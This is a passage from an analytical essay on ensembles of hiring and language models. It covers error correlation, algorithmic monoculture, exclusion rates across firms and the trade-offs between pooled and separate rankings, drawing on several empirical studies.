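The 1994 identity concerns a fixed set of trained models. Wood and colleagues extend it to the process that produces them, by averaging over the training sets that the designer might have drawn. Apart from unavoidable noise, the result is:

expected error of the ensemble = average bias + average variance − diversity

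Here, bias is the error in a model's average prediction over many training sets, variance is how much its predictions change from one training set to another, and diversity is the expected ambiguity. If all the models come from the same training method, diversity cannot exceed the average variance, so retraining can remove variance but not bias. Only different kinds of models with biases in opposite directions can cancel bias.

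Wood and colleagues prove similar results for several other measures of error, each with its own aggregation rule. In one of their experiments on handwritten-digit recognition, ensembles of small networks were more diverse, but ensembles of larger networks performed better because each member was more accurate.

No such formula exists for decisions that are simply right or wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that for these decisions, the effect of disagreement depends on the correct answer, whatever the aggregation rule. Suppose three models vote independently, and each has a 60% chance of accepting a particular applicant. The majority accepts that applicant 65% of the time. If the applicant is qualified, voting reduces the error rate from 40% to 35%. If the applicant is unqualified, voting raises it from 60% to 65%, even though the models disagree just as much. Voting amplifies whatever most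 models tend to do, so a qualified applicant whom most of them misjudge is more likely to be rejected by a vote than by a single model.

Cohen and colleagues add that models can agree about almost everyone and still make separate mistakes. Suppose each of three models is wrong about ten people in a thousand, with no overlap. They disagree about only 30 people, and a majority vote is always right. Now suppose three other models are all wrong about the same 40 people, and each is also wrong about 60 people whom the other two get right. These models disagree about 180 people, six times as many, but the majority is wrong about 40.

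### Sources of difference

How much models' errors differ depends on what their designers vary. Suppose a model's error variance is 0.25, of which 0.05 comes from the random seed, 0.05 from the sample of training data and 0.15 from relevant facts missing from the application. Models that differ only in their seeds then have an error correlation of 0.8, and even an unlimited number of them would reject the applicant worth 1.0 about 28% of the time. If each model also has its own training sample, the correlation falls to 0.6 and the rejection rate for an unlimited number of models falls to 24%. The error from the missing facts remains until some model uses new information.

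Repeated runs of one model can look more independent than they are. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a model's repeated answers to estimation questions varied almost independently around its own average, but different models' averages tended to be wrong about the same questions and in the same direction. Averaging many answers from one model brings the result closer to that model's typical answer, which may be far from the truth. Similarly, in a panel of language models that *SynthAVE* (2026) examined, a new prompt added little compared with a model from a new family.

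When data are limited, training models on separate samples leaves each with fewer examples to learn from. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on 200 examples and withheld a different 40 from each. The ensemble's error was about the same as when every network used all 200, so the added disagreement roughly made up for the lost data. In other set-ups, they found that withholding examples could either raise or lower the ensemble's error.

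Giving models different features can help more than the variance formula suggests. Suppose an applicant's value is skill plus diligence, and one model measures only skill while another measures only diligence. An applicant with 8 for skill and 2 for diligence is worth 10, and one with 3 and 9 is worth 12. Each model misses one of the two qualities, but averaging their scores gives 5 and 6, which puts the applicants in the right order, as it would for any other pair. The benefit disappears if both models rely mostly on the same CV. Wang and colleagues conclude that combining forecasts is unlikely to improve accuracy if they rest on the same or highly overlapping information.

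Another problem is that models with different prediction targets can disagree even when each predicts its own target perfectly. Suppose an applicant's job performance would be 70, but the firm's past recruiters would have rated the applicant 82 because they favoured a certain university. If one model predicts the performance perfectly and another predicts the rating perfectly, their mean is 76. Measured against performance, the models' average squared error is 72 and the ambiguity is 36, so disagreement appears to have halved the error. Yet the performance model alone has no error, and the mean still includes half of the 12 points that the recruiters would have added for the university.

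A designer who looks only for low correlation might therefore choose models that predict the wrong thing. Firms first have to agree on what the ranking should predict, then measure every model's errors against that.

### Many models from one dataset

Cohen and colleagues ask how independent models can be when firms or vendors must all train on the same records. They consider a supplier that trains k models on one dataset and gives one to each of k firms. Each model has to be accurate, and the chance that all of them are wrong about the same person should be close to what it would be if each had been trained on its own dataset. They call this joint mistake the conjunctive error.

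The average conjunctive error over a population can be low even if every model is almost certain to be wrong about a few people. Cohen and colleagues therefore also study the risk for each individual, treating only the training data and seeds as random. Let q be the probability that one newly trained model is wrong about a particular person. If k models are trained on separate datasets, the probability that all are wrong is qᵏ. Adding models helps little when q is close to 1, but an accurate training method keeps q below one half for most people. For example, if the method produces a model with an overall error rate of at most 2% in at least 99% of training runs, q can be one half or more for at most 6% of people.

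#### Errors from seeds and errors from samples

With only one dataset, the result depends on what causes the models' mistakes. Cohen and colleagues imagine a table for one person, with a row for every possible seed and a column for every possible training sample. Each cell shows whether the resulting model is right about that person. The supplier draws one column at random and then k rows.

Suppose q, the share of cells that are wrong, is 20%. A single model then fails 20% of the time, however the wrong cells are arranged. If they fill whole columns, only the training sample determines whether a model fails, so five models trained on the same sample all fail 20% of the time. If they fill whole rows, only the seed matters, and the probability that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about three in 10,000.

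Replicability, which researchers usually want for consistency, has another use here. A training method is replicable if, with the same seed, it usually produces the same model from two different samples. Cohen and colleagues need only a weaker version, in which the two models usually make the same prediction about any given person. Let ρ be the highest probability, for any person, that the two predictions differ. If ρ is small, the wrong cells lie mostly in rows, so new seeds help.

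The proof has three steps. Each seed has a usual verdict on the person, which is the one it gives for most samples. A seed's usual verdict can be wrong only if the seed errs on at least half of the samples, and since the average error rate is q, at most a share 2q of seeds can do so. Next, call a sample bad if more than a share √ρ of the seeds depart from their usual verdict on it. Departures happen with an average probability of at most ρ, so at most a share √ρ of samples are bad. On any other sample, a random seed is wrong with a probability of at most 2q + √ρ, and therefore:

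probability that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, the bound for ten models is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But this bound holds only for samples that are not bad, and up to 10% may be bad. The proof also works with other definitions of a bad sample. Using the best definition and counting bad samples as failures gives an overall bound of about 3%. That is lower than the 10% for one shared model, but far from what ten separate datasets would give.

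Replicability also takes a lot of data. The amount needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ² or faster, which is a factor of 10,000 when ρ is 1%. Cohen and colleagues recommend collecting k separate samples instead, unless someone needs replicability for another reason.

#### When a group is missing from the data

Errors that come from the sample impose a limit that no training method can avoid. Cohen and colleagues prove that in some cases, reducing one person's risk of failing everywhere to a level γ requires a dataset larger by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). Using more models does not change this requirement.

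The rare group of qualified people described earlier, who make up one in 500 of the population, shows why. A sample of 500 people has a 37% risk of including none of them. Reducing this risk to 1% takes about 2,300 people, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 1,150 more.

A model could accept unfamiliar people at random, but only a few before its mistakes made it too inaccurate. In the proof, all k models together can cover less than half of the unseen possibilities, so when the group is missing from the data, there is a substantial chance that every model rejects its members. The theorem describes a worst case. A useful feature might let models recognise such people by their resemblance to others, but retraining with new random seeds alone would not.

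Sharing a pretrained model can have a similar effect. Many vendors may adapt the same general model, and a flaw in it can then reach every version. Suppose one general model in ten is flawed. A version adapted from a flawed model has a 90% chance of misjudging a certain person, compared with 5% for a version adapted from any other model. If five vendors start from five independently built general models, all five versions misjudge the person about 0.0045% of the time. If they all start from the same model, this happens 5.9% of the time.

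#### Splitting the data

A supplier with one dataset can also train models on separate parts of it. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Aden-Ali and colleagues for two models trained on separate random halves of 2n examples. The probability that both models are wrong about a random person is at most of the order of d/n, where d measures how complex the possible rules are. One model trained on all the data can have an error rate of the order of (d/n) log(n/d). If d is 10 and n is 10,000, the logarithm is about 7, so the improvement could be large, but the result leaves out constant factors.

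The result assumes that some available rule is always right and that the training data contain no wrong labels. Hiring records do not meet these conditions. If every available rule misjudges some people, models trained on separate halves of the data may misjudge the same ones. Cohen and colleagues note that the average error rate then does not determine how often the models fail together. If the average error rate is 10%, two independently trained models could both be wrong anywhere from 1% to 10% of the time.

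#### From separate firms to a pooled ranking

Cohen and colleagues keep the models separate and count a person as safe if at least one model is right, whereas a pooled vote needs most of the models to be right. In the example where seeds determine everything and q is 20%, all five models fail together about 0.03% of the time, but a majority fails 5.8% of the time. The vote is still much better than one model, and it improves further as models are added.

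A majority vote hurts qualified applicants whom most models tend to misjudge. If each of five independent models has a 60% chance of rejecting such an applicant, all five do so only 8% of the time, but a majority does so 68% of the time. Adding models lowers the first figure and raises the second. Accepting anyone whom at least one model accepts would give these applicants more chances, but it would also let in more unqualified people. If each of five models wrongly accepts an unqualified applicant 20% of the time, at least one does so 67% of the time. Conjunctive error includes only cases where every model is wrong, so it leaves out most of these wrongful acceptances.

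The result about splitting data carries over most directly, since Aden-Ali and colleagues originally used it to study pooling. They trained three models on separate parts of the data and took a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least two models are wrong together, so it is accurate if each pair rarely fails together. The limits also carry over. If a group is missing from the data and every model rejects its members, ten firms using separate models will reject them, and so will any average or vote of those ten models.

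## How different real models are

In the ten-firm example, pooling ten models halves a strong applicant's risk of rejection only if the models' errors correlate at about 0.27 or lower. Hiring records do not show how rejected applicants would have performed, so they cannot show directly whether real models come close to this. Several studies instead count how often every model rejects the same person.

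This line of work began with the 2022 study of shared components, in which Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data had more similar outcomes. The results for shared foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks) were more complicated. In 2023 Toups, Bommasani and colleagues applied the same approach to machine learning systems already in use and again found homogeneous outcomes. Neither study followed real job applicants from one employer to another.

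### Applicants whom every model rejects

The pymetrics records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish a client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The models largely used the same games, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. On average, the models marked 42% of applications "do not recommend".

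Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of the people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with an expected 0.02% if each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, or 0.1% if each had rejected half. The observed rate was also significantly higher than the researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, for every number of applications.

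The figure for ten applications is based on very few people. About 84% of applicants applied only once and just 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people. The overall finding is more secure, because the same pattern appears among the 368,000 people who applied to two positions. The pattern also isn't mainly a result of employers using identical models, since few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers, even though 42 models served more than one company.

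The vendor's models always give the same answer to the same input, so pymetrics could also run them on people who had never applied for the job. It ran 495 models on 939 randomly chosen applicants, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Since nobody applies for every job, Bommasani and colleagues then narrowed each person's set to the models that person had faced and any others that had assessed some of the same applicants, an average of 145 models. With models drawn at random from this set, an applicant needed 25 applications before the risk of getting no recommendation fell below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

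Results for individual applicants vary a lot around those averages. If only 52 of the 495 models recommend an applicant, there is still about a 6% chance that none of 25 models chosen at random will do so. A recommendation only puts the application in front of a recruiter.

An exclusion rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. In the pymetrics data it was 10% after four applications and 4% after ten, and in the simulation it was zero after 495. This may partly explain why *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) reached a milder conclusion about language models. It compared 50 models, with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were noticeably similar, but people rarely faced rejection with no way around it. Changing the prompt produced some variety even within a single model. The study's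 code repository, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, describes a selection limited to models within 5 percentage points of the best one's accuracy, so the variety does not come from including poor models.

However, a few favourable models help an applicant only if firms keep separate rankings. The person whom 52 models recommend could find a firm that uses one of them. In a shared ensemble of all 495, the other 443 models would outvote those 52 at every firm. Evidence that almost everyone has some model in their favour therefore supports keeping models separate, and gives little reason to expect that pooling them would help the same people.

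Kim and colleagues found that more applicants were excluded when firms used fewer models. In their test with 20 firms, described earlier, about 20% of applicants got no interview when firms chose language models at random. The figure was only slightly higher when all firms used models from one company, or when each firm used some company's newest model. If every firm had used the same model, 75% of applicants would have got no interview. Most of the second chances in this test therefore came from firms using different models at all, and choosing suppliers carefully added little.

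Bone and colleagues tested ten open language models on invented applicants and found an exclusion rate of 17.3%. They showed each model a vacancy and two candidate profiles, and asked which candidate to call for interview. Each model answered 20 times, with the order of the profiles reversed in half the runs. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

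Bone and colleagues don't report the exclusion rate that independent models would produce, but it is easy to estimate. Both profiles come from the same distribution, so a model should prefer each about half the time. The chance that at least nine of ten independent models prefer the rival is then about 1%. If all the models always agreed, the exclusion rate would be about 50%. The observed rate is well inside this range. It may overstate the problem, though, because each applicant faced the same rival every time, whereas the competition varies at real firms. The models may have agreed simply because the rival was better suited to the job.

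All of these figures describe screening, not how many people end up without a job.

### Why independent decisions are a poor standard

Even models with completely separate errors should agree about weak applicants, which raises exclusion above the independence baseline. In the earlier ten-firm example, ten models with independent errors left 49% of applicants without an interview. That is almost nine times the 5.6% (0.75¹⁰) expected if the firms' decisions had been independent.

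With twenty such models, 43% of applicants would get no interview, more than twice the 20% that Kim and colleagues found with real language models. That 20% could therefore come from shared mistakes, from sound agreement about who suits the job, or from both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable if certain résumés are clearly poor fits.

Bommasani and colleagues tried to support their baseline with data from employers that, as far as they could tell, shared no vendor. The data came from Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, who sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large companies. The baseline fit these data well. Of the 124 fictitious applicants with ten applications, four (3.2%) got no callbacks, compared with a prediction of eight (6.4%). Across all numbers of applications, the results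 showed no significant departure from independence in a statistical test.

At first sight, the pymetrics results look very different. Pymetrics applications succeeded 58% of the time and fictitious ones only about 24%, yet applicants who made ten applications were about equally likely to fail every time in both groups. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that pymetrics applicants may have failed every time more often than their success rate would imply because one vendor assessed them all.

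The experimenters designed the fictitious applicants' résumés to be equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants for all the firms to reject. Real applicants vary in ability, and some would fail repeatedly even if every employer had its own independently built model. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a common vendor from that of ordinary differences between people.

Another problem is that the experimenters generally did not send exactly the same résumé to several firms, so Bommasani and colleagues had to decide which résumés counted as the same person. They matched them on names, race, gender, age group and a few other details, and ignored the home address, which varied with the location of the job. If an employer's software had reacted to some other detail of the text, this matching could have missed it. The fictitious applicants also applied only for entry-level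 jobs in the United States, whereas the pymetrics jobs went up to director level and attracted applicants from around the world. The outcome recorded for the fictitious applicants was a callback from the employer, which might reflect a person's judgement, an algorithm's or both.

Bommasani and colleagues have no outside measure of how good the applicants were or how accurate the models were, so they cannot say how many of the people with ten rejections would have done well in any of the jobs.

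The games themselves could also explain part of the excess. If someone played them while tired or distracted, every model received the same poor results for the next 330 days, regardless of which employees it had learned from. Averaging the models would not remove this error, but playing the games again might.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards that record how language models answer multiple-choice questions with known correct answers. They took data on 349 models and 12,032 questions from the company Hugging Face's leaderboard, and on 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

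When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard it was 42%, compared with 13%. A few pairs gave almost identical wrong answers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

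More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. On HELM, a regression estimates that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company adds about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8.

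This is a problem for anyone building an ensemble, because the best available models also make more similar errors. Buying from different suppliers may not help much either. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about hiring vendors, citing *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Models from different companies can reject the same people, and models from a single company may be more or less varied depending on how it builds them. Cohen and colleagues note that many tasks have many possible models that are equally accurate but disagree about individuals, though standard training often fails to produce this variety unless someone deliberately aims for it.

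Bone and colleagues traced some of the similarity to post-training, when developers take a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further to follow instructions and give better answers. They tested each of their ten models before and after this stage. Leaving aside reactions to race, gender and age, the average correlation between two models' choices was 0.38 higher afterward. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

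Part of this increase reflects better judgement. Candidates' fit with the vacancy, based on job titles, degrees and skills, explained 9.3% of the variation in the original models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. Models that all learn to recognise a suitable candidate will agree more, even if their remaining mistakes are unrelated. The candidates were invented and had no job performance to check, so the experiment cannot show how much of the new agreement was correct.

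Accuracy may also matter more than variety to firms that keep their models separate. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, with 15 firms and 30 hand-rated applicants, firms hired the best applicants when they used the newest models from five companies. These models were more accurate than randomly chosen ones, but also more alike. The simulation did not pool scores, so it does not show whether averaging more varied models would have done better.

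### What the résumé scores imply for an ensemble

The same study provides the most direct evidence on error correlation in hiring. Twenty language models from five companies scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves and treated the difference between a model's score and the human rating as the model's error. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

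If that is right, the twenty models are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of models. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise that number above 1.54.

However, the human ratings contain errors of their own, and this inflates the correlation. Suppose a résumé deserves a 6 and the person rating it gives it an 8. Two models that correctly give it a 6 both appear to be 2 points too low. More generally:

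measured error = model's error − human rater's error

The second term is the same for every model, so it makes the models' errors look more alike than they are. If the human errors are unrelated to the models' errors, and n is the variance of the human errors divided by that of a single model's errors, then:

measured correlation = (true correlation + n) / (1 + n)

The table shows what a measured correlation of 0.65 would mean for different amounts of human error. The last column is for the strong applicant in the ten-firm example, whom a single model rejects 31% of the time. The ensemble now has twenty models.

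| Variance of human errors | True error correlation | Effective number of twenty models | Strong applicant rejected by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Half that of a model | 0.48 | 2.0 | 21% |
| Same as that of a model | 0.30 | 3.0 | 15% |

Twenty models would halve this applicant's risk only if the human ratings were as unreliable as the models' scores. That is possible, since Kim and colleagues stress that judgements of résumés are subjective. Having a second person rate the same résumés independently would help show how large the human errors are.

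Differences in how people and models use the scale can also inflate the correlation. Suppose the human rater gives one résumé a 9 and another a 2, while every model avoids extremes and gives them a 7 and a 5. Every model is 2 points too low on the first and 3 points too high on the second, so their measured errors match perfectly. Yet every model puts the two applicants in the right order, so these errors don't matter to a firm that only needs a ranking.

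Shared prejudice, by contrast, could make the true error correlation higher than the table suggests. If the human rater and all the models add 2 points for a famous former employer, subtracting the human rating removes that prejudice from the measured errors. The evidence is too uncertain to give a single figure, but an effective number between about 1.5 and 3 seems a reasonable guess for language models that read the same résumés. The nine language-model judges mentioned earlier were worth 2.18 independent ones, which is within this range.

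Replacing the human rater with another language model would probably make matters worse. Kim and colleagues tried this with the exam questions and found that the judging model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. It therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. A designer who used such a judge to choose an ensemble would miss the errors that pooling cannot remove.

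### Difficult cases and the choice of baseline

Models may also fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that whether models seem to agree too much depends on how far the baseline accounts for question difficulty. Garg also worked on the language-model study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan on the original theory of monoculture, both of which the paper reconsiders or builds on.

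Suppose two models are each right about 70% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent across the whole pool, they are both right or both wrong 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Now suppose each model is right 95% of the time on the half of applicants who are easy to judge, and 45% of the time on the other half. Each model is still right 70% of the time overall, and their mistakes on any given applicant are still independent. But they now agree 70.5% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.30. The additional agreement would count as monoculture under a baseline that ignores difficulty, but not under one that accounts for it.

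Jo and colleagues applied this idea to the two leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Once they allowed questions to differ in difficulty, the excess correlation between models fell substantially, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

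The method can also hide similarity, because it estimates each question's difficulty from the same models it is testing. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models hardly seemed correlated, even though they probably share much of their design and training. Questions that all of them got wrong looked very hard. The similarity among OpenAI's models became visible as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions. Similarly, 40 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) trained to predict income from census data seemed unrelated until the researchers added other kinds of model to the comparison.

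A flexible enough baseline can explain away any agreement between models. With three models, for example, one can sort applicants into eight groups by which models judge them correctly. Within each group, every model is either always right or always wrong, so no correlation remains. Jo and colleagues prove that such an explanation always exists, for any number of models. They conclude that analysts should choose a baseline by asking what kinds of agreement they consider acceptable, then check whether their results hold under other reasonable choices.

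On HELM, Jo and colleagues found that nearly all the differences between models are differences in overall ability. They cannot tell whether the models are truly independent or too alike for the method to detect their similarity. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models form two clusters that seem to reflect who built them and which family they belong to, rather than the subjects they are good at. Jo and colleagues regard this as evidence of some real monoculture.

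But shared mistakes harm an ensemble just as much when the difficulty of the cases explains them. In hiring, the equivalent of a hard exam question may be a good applicant whom most models underrate. Suppose the applicants in the example above are all qualified, and half of them are hard for models to recognise as qualified. A single model wrongly rejects 30% of the whole group. A majority vote of a very large number of models accepts everyone in the easy half and rejects everyone in the hard half, so it wrongly rejects 50%.

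Difficulty matters more to the case for separate rankings. If ten firms each use their own model with a fixed cutoff, an applicant from the hard half has only a 0.25% chance of being rejected by all ten, because each model has a 45% chance of judging that person correctly. If the models made identical mistakes, the chance would be 55%. Someone deciding whether to pool models therefore needs to know the full error correlation, including the part that comes from hard cases. They also need to know whether most models or all models misjudge a hard case, to tell whether separate models offer second chances.

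### Biases that point the same way

Bone and colleagues also measured how the ten models treated different groups, by changing the name and graduation date on a profile while keeping the qualifications the same. After post-training, all ten models were less likely to choose older applicants, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. An average of the ten would be less biased than the worst models, but it would still favour younger applicants, because no model has the opposite bias to offset the others.

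The models varied more in how they treated race and gender. On average, post-training made them slightly more favourable to Black and female applicants, but a few models accounted for much of the change. Without the two most affected models, the shift for race almost disappears. Pooling the models would reduce the influence of such outliers on any one applicant's result, but it would not remove the general tendency to favour Black and female applicants.

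The age bias affects who gets excluded. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants whose graduation date implied they were 45 or older, and 14.5% for those who seemed to be 35 or younger. Across all eight combinations of race, gender and age, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, compared with 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training. Bone and colleagues say this made inequality worse, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates did grow from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points. But the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest fell from almost three to less than two.

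The researchers could examine intermediate versions of one family of models, Olmo. The age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from examples of good answers. The same step brought the largest improvement in matching candidates' qualifications to the job. Removing this step to make models more varied would therefore also make them worse at choosing people.

### No test yet of a pooled ranking

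None of these studies combines its models into one ranking and measures who is excluded across firms. Bommasani and colleagues examined models that each predicted fit for a particular job, so averaging them would not give a sensible ranking for any one job. Kim and colleagues compared markets in which each firm used one model at a time. Bone and colleagues counted how many separate models rejected each applicant. The studies of language-model panels described earlier measured accuracy, not access to jobs.

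Kim and colleagues have published their scores, so a researcher could run a small test by averaging the twenty models' scores for each job and comparing the result with separate rankings. The test could not settle much, because only 30 of the résumés have human ratings. The top quarter is therefore seven or eight people, and misjudging one of them would change the ensemble's error rate in that group by about 13 percentage points.

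## Designs between one ranking and many

Many arrangements fall between ten firms that each use their own model and ten firms that share one pooled ranking. If all firms want the same people, none of these arrangements can be perfectly accurate and also spread applicants' chances, because firms that knew everyone's true value would all have the same list. Any spread has to come from errors, deliberate chance or real differences in what firms need.

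### Giving each firm part of the ensemble

Suppose a supplier has k models whose errors are independent, each with variance s², and each firm averages m of them chosen at random. A firm's error variance is then s²/m. Two firms' errors are related only through the models they have in common. Each of one firm's m models has a chance of m/k of being among the other's, so the firms share m²/k models on average. Each shared model adds s²/m² to the covariance of the two averages, which comes to s²/k in total. Dividing by the variance gives:

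error correlation between two firms = (s²/k) / (s²/m) = m/k

The error variance multiplied by this correlation is always s²/k, so halving a firm's error variance doubles its error correlation with other firms.

The table applies this to the ten-firm example, where each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants and a single model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Models per firm | Error variance | Error correlation between firms | Average true value of interviewees | No interview anywhere, true value 1.0 | No interview anywhere, true value 0.5 |
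|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.3 | 1.22 | 0.1% | about 25% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 1 | 1.26 | 2% | 88% |

Three models per firm look like a good compromise. Firms get about 70% of the improvement in interviewees that they would get from using all ten, and the borderline applicant still has about a 75% chance of an interview somewhere, compared with 12% when firms use all ten. Adding more than three mainly makes the firms' lists more alike.

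If ten firms each pick one of ten models at random, they use only about 6.5 different models on average. A supplier that gave each firm a different model would cut the borderline applicant's risk from 10% to 2.6% without making any firm less accurate. With three models per firm, using every model equally often lowers the average correlation between firms from 0.3 to 0.22. If there are only two firms, each can have five models of its own, so both get a fifth of a single model's error variance and their errors are uncorrelated.

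The compromise makes less sense if firms hire directly from their rankings and the total number of jobs is fixed, because spreading out the offers then doesn't create more of them.

### Separate ensembles can converge

Firms can also lose the spread without sharing a single model. Suppose each firm trains k models of its own, but everyone uses similar data, so that any two models in the market have an error correlation of r, whoever built them. Each firm's average has an error variance of s²(r + (1 − r)/k), by the earlier formula. The covariance between two firms' averages is rs², because the errors that all models share do not cancel. Therefore:

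error correlation between two ensembles = r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

Averaging models makes firms more alike because it cancels only the errors that differ between firms and leaves the ones they share. If the correlation between any two models is 0.5 and each firm averages ten models of its own, the correlation between firms rises from 0.5 to 0.91. With a hundred models each, it rises to 0.99.

Better decisions at every firm can therefore leave a good applicant worse off. In the ten-firm example with r at 0.5, a firm with one model rejects the applicant worth 1.0 about 31% of the time, and all ten firms reject this applicant 2.6% of the time. If each firm builds its own ensemble of ten models, any one firm rejects the applicant 22% of the time, but all ten reject them about 10% of the time. For the applicant worth 0.5, the risk of getting no interviews rises from 24% to 55%.

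Shared errors also weaken the compromise of giving each firm three of the supplier's ten models. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between two firms' errors is 0.83, compared with 0.3 if the models' errors were independent. The language models that Kim and colleagues tested on résumés may have had an error correlation of about 0.5.

### Removing arbitrary decisions

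Some researchers build ensembles so that separately trained systems will agree. They are responding to model multiplicity, where many models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. A rejection can depend on which of these models a firm happened to train, which seems a poor reason to turn someone down.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured how often models that differ only in their random seed disagree. They trained hundreds of neural networks on each of seven datasets and compared 24 at a time on most datasets. On a small credit-risk dataset, at least two of the 24 models disagreed on 57% of the people. On the other datasets, the figure was about 4% to 10%. Two credit models of similar accuracy also shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. An applicant turned down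 by several lenders with different models might therefore get a different explanation from each.

One design is an ensemble that sometimes gives no answer. Its models vote, and it gives an answer only if a statistical test shows that the result is unlikely to have come from an even split. At the usual 5% level, five models are too few, because even a unanimous vote has a 6.25% chance of arising from fair coin tosses. With ten models, at least nine must agree. No two ensembles of ten or more models gave different answers on any test case that both answered. Ensembles of ten gave no answer on 3–6% of cases in six of the datasets, and on 29% in the credit data.

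Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, varied the training sample instead of the seed. They define self-consistency as the probability that two models trained by the same process on different samples agree about a person. If a share p of the models accepts someone, this probability is p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, nearly a quarter of people had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so the prediction for them depended largely on which sample the model was trained on.

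Cooper and colleagues also let an ensemble decline to decide, which in their main tests it did whenever self-consistency was below 0.75. With 101 models, this means at least 87 have to agree. On a dataset for predicting income, a single model was wrong about 17% of people. The ensemble was wrong about 8% of those it decided, and those it declined to decide were much harder to predict, with an error rate of nearly 40%. But an ensemble can decline to decide for many people, including almost half of those in COMPAS. Averaging models first and then taking a vote among the averages reduces this number, but the error rate on the income data was 14% with this method.

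For an applicant to many firms, consistency helps only if the consistent answer is right. Suppose 90% of the models that could be trained on a dataset wrongly reject a qualified person. If ten firms each independently trained one model on that dataset, all ten would reject this person 35% of the time. If each firm instead trained its own large ensemble, all ten would reject the person almost every time, and the votes would be decisive enough to pass either test. Cohen and colleagues likewise note that models that all make the same mistake have perfect self-consistency and the worst possible joint error.

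An ensemble may give no decision when its models disagree about an applicant. Cooper and colleagues suggest leaving such cases to a process that doesn't use machine learning. If each firm's recruiters read these applications separately, the applicants get several independent judgements, while everyone else gets the ensemble's consistent answer. But if firms treat "undecided" as a rejection, they all reject the same applicants.

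*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of this research, concludes that some controlled multiplicity is desirable where uniform decisions are a greater worry than arbitrary ones. But Cohen and colleagues point out that a supplier can know varied models exist without knowing how to find ones with complementary errors.

### Interviewing anyone whom one model rates highly

With a shared ensemble, every firm could instead interview anyone whom at least one of the ten models ranks in its top quarter, so an applicant whom the other nine ranked too low could still get an interview. This is the maximum rule with a fixed cutoff, and it gives unusual and borderline applicants the same chance of an interview somewhere as ten separate models do.

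However, each firm in the ten-firm example would have to conduct about twice as many interviews, because 51% of applicants have at least one nomination. The interviewees' average true value would fall from 1.26 under the mean to about 0.75. Adding models makes this worse, since with twenty models 57% of the pool would have at least one nomination.

If firms cannot take on the extra interviews, they have to raise the nomination cutoff, and the borderline applicant's risk of getting nothing rises to 77%, as it did when the number of jobs was fixed. Firms could instead divide the nominees among themselves, but they would again be using separate lists.

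### Weights that suit each firm

One supplier can also give different firms different rankings from the same models. Hedden and Raghavan mention algorithms that estimate how well a candidate would fit a particular firm, and accept that this departs from the strict monoculture they defend. This is the only design here that can both spread applicants' chances and make firms' choices more accurate, but only if the firms need different people.

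Suppose one model measures skill and another diligence, and three applicants have these scores:

| | Skill | Diligence | Equal weights | Firm that needs skill (80/20) | Firm that needs diligence (20/80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Ben | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Chloe | 3 | 9 | 6 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

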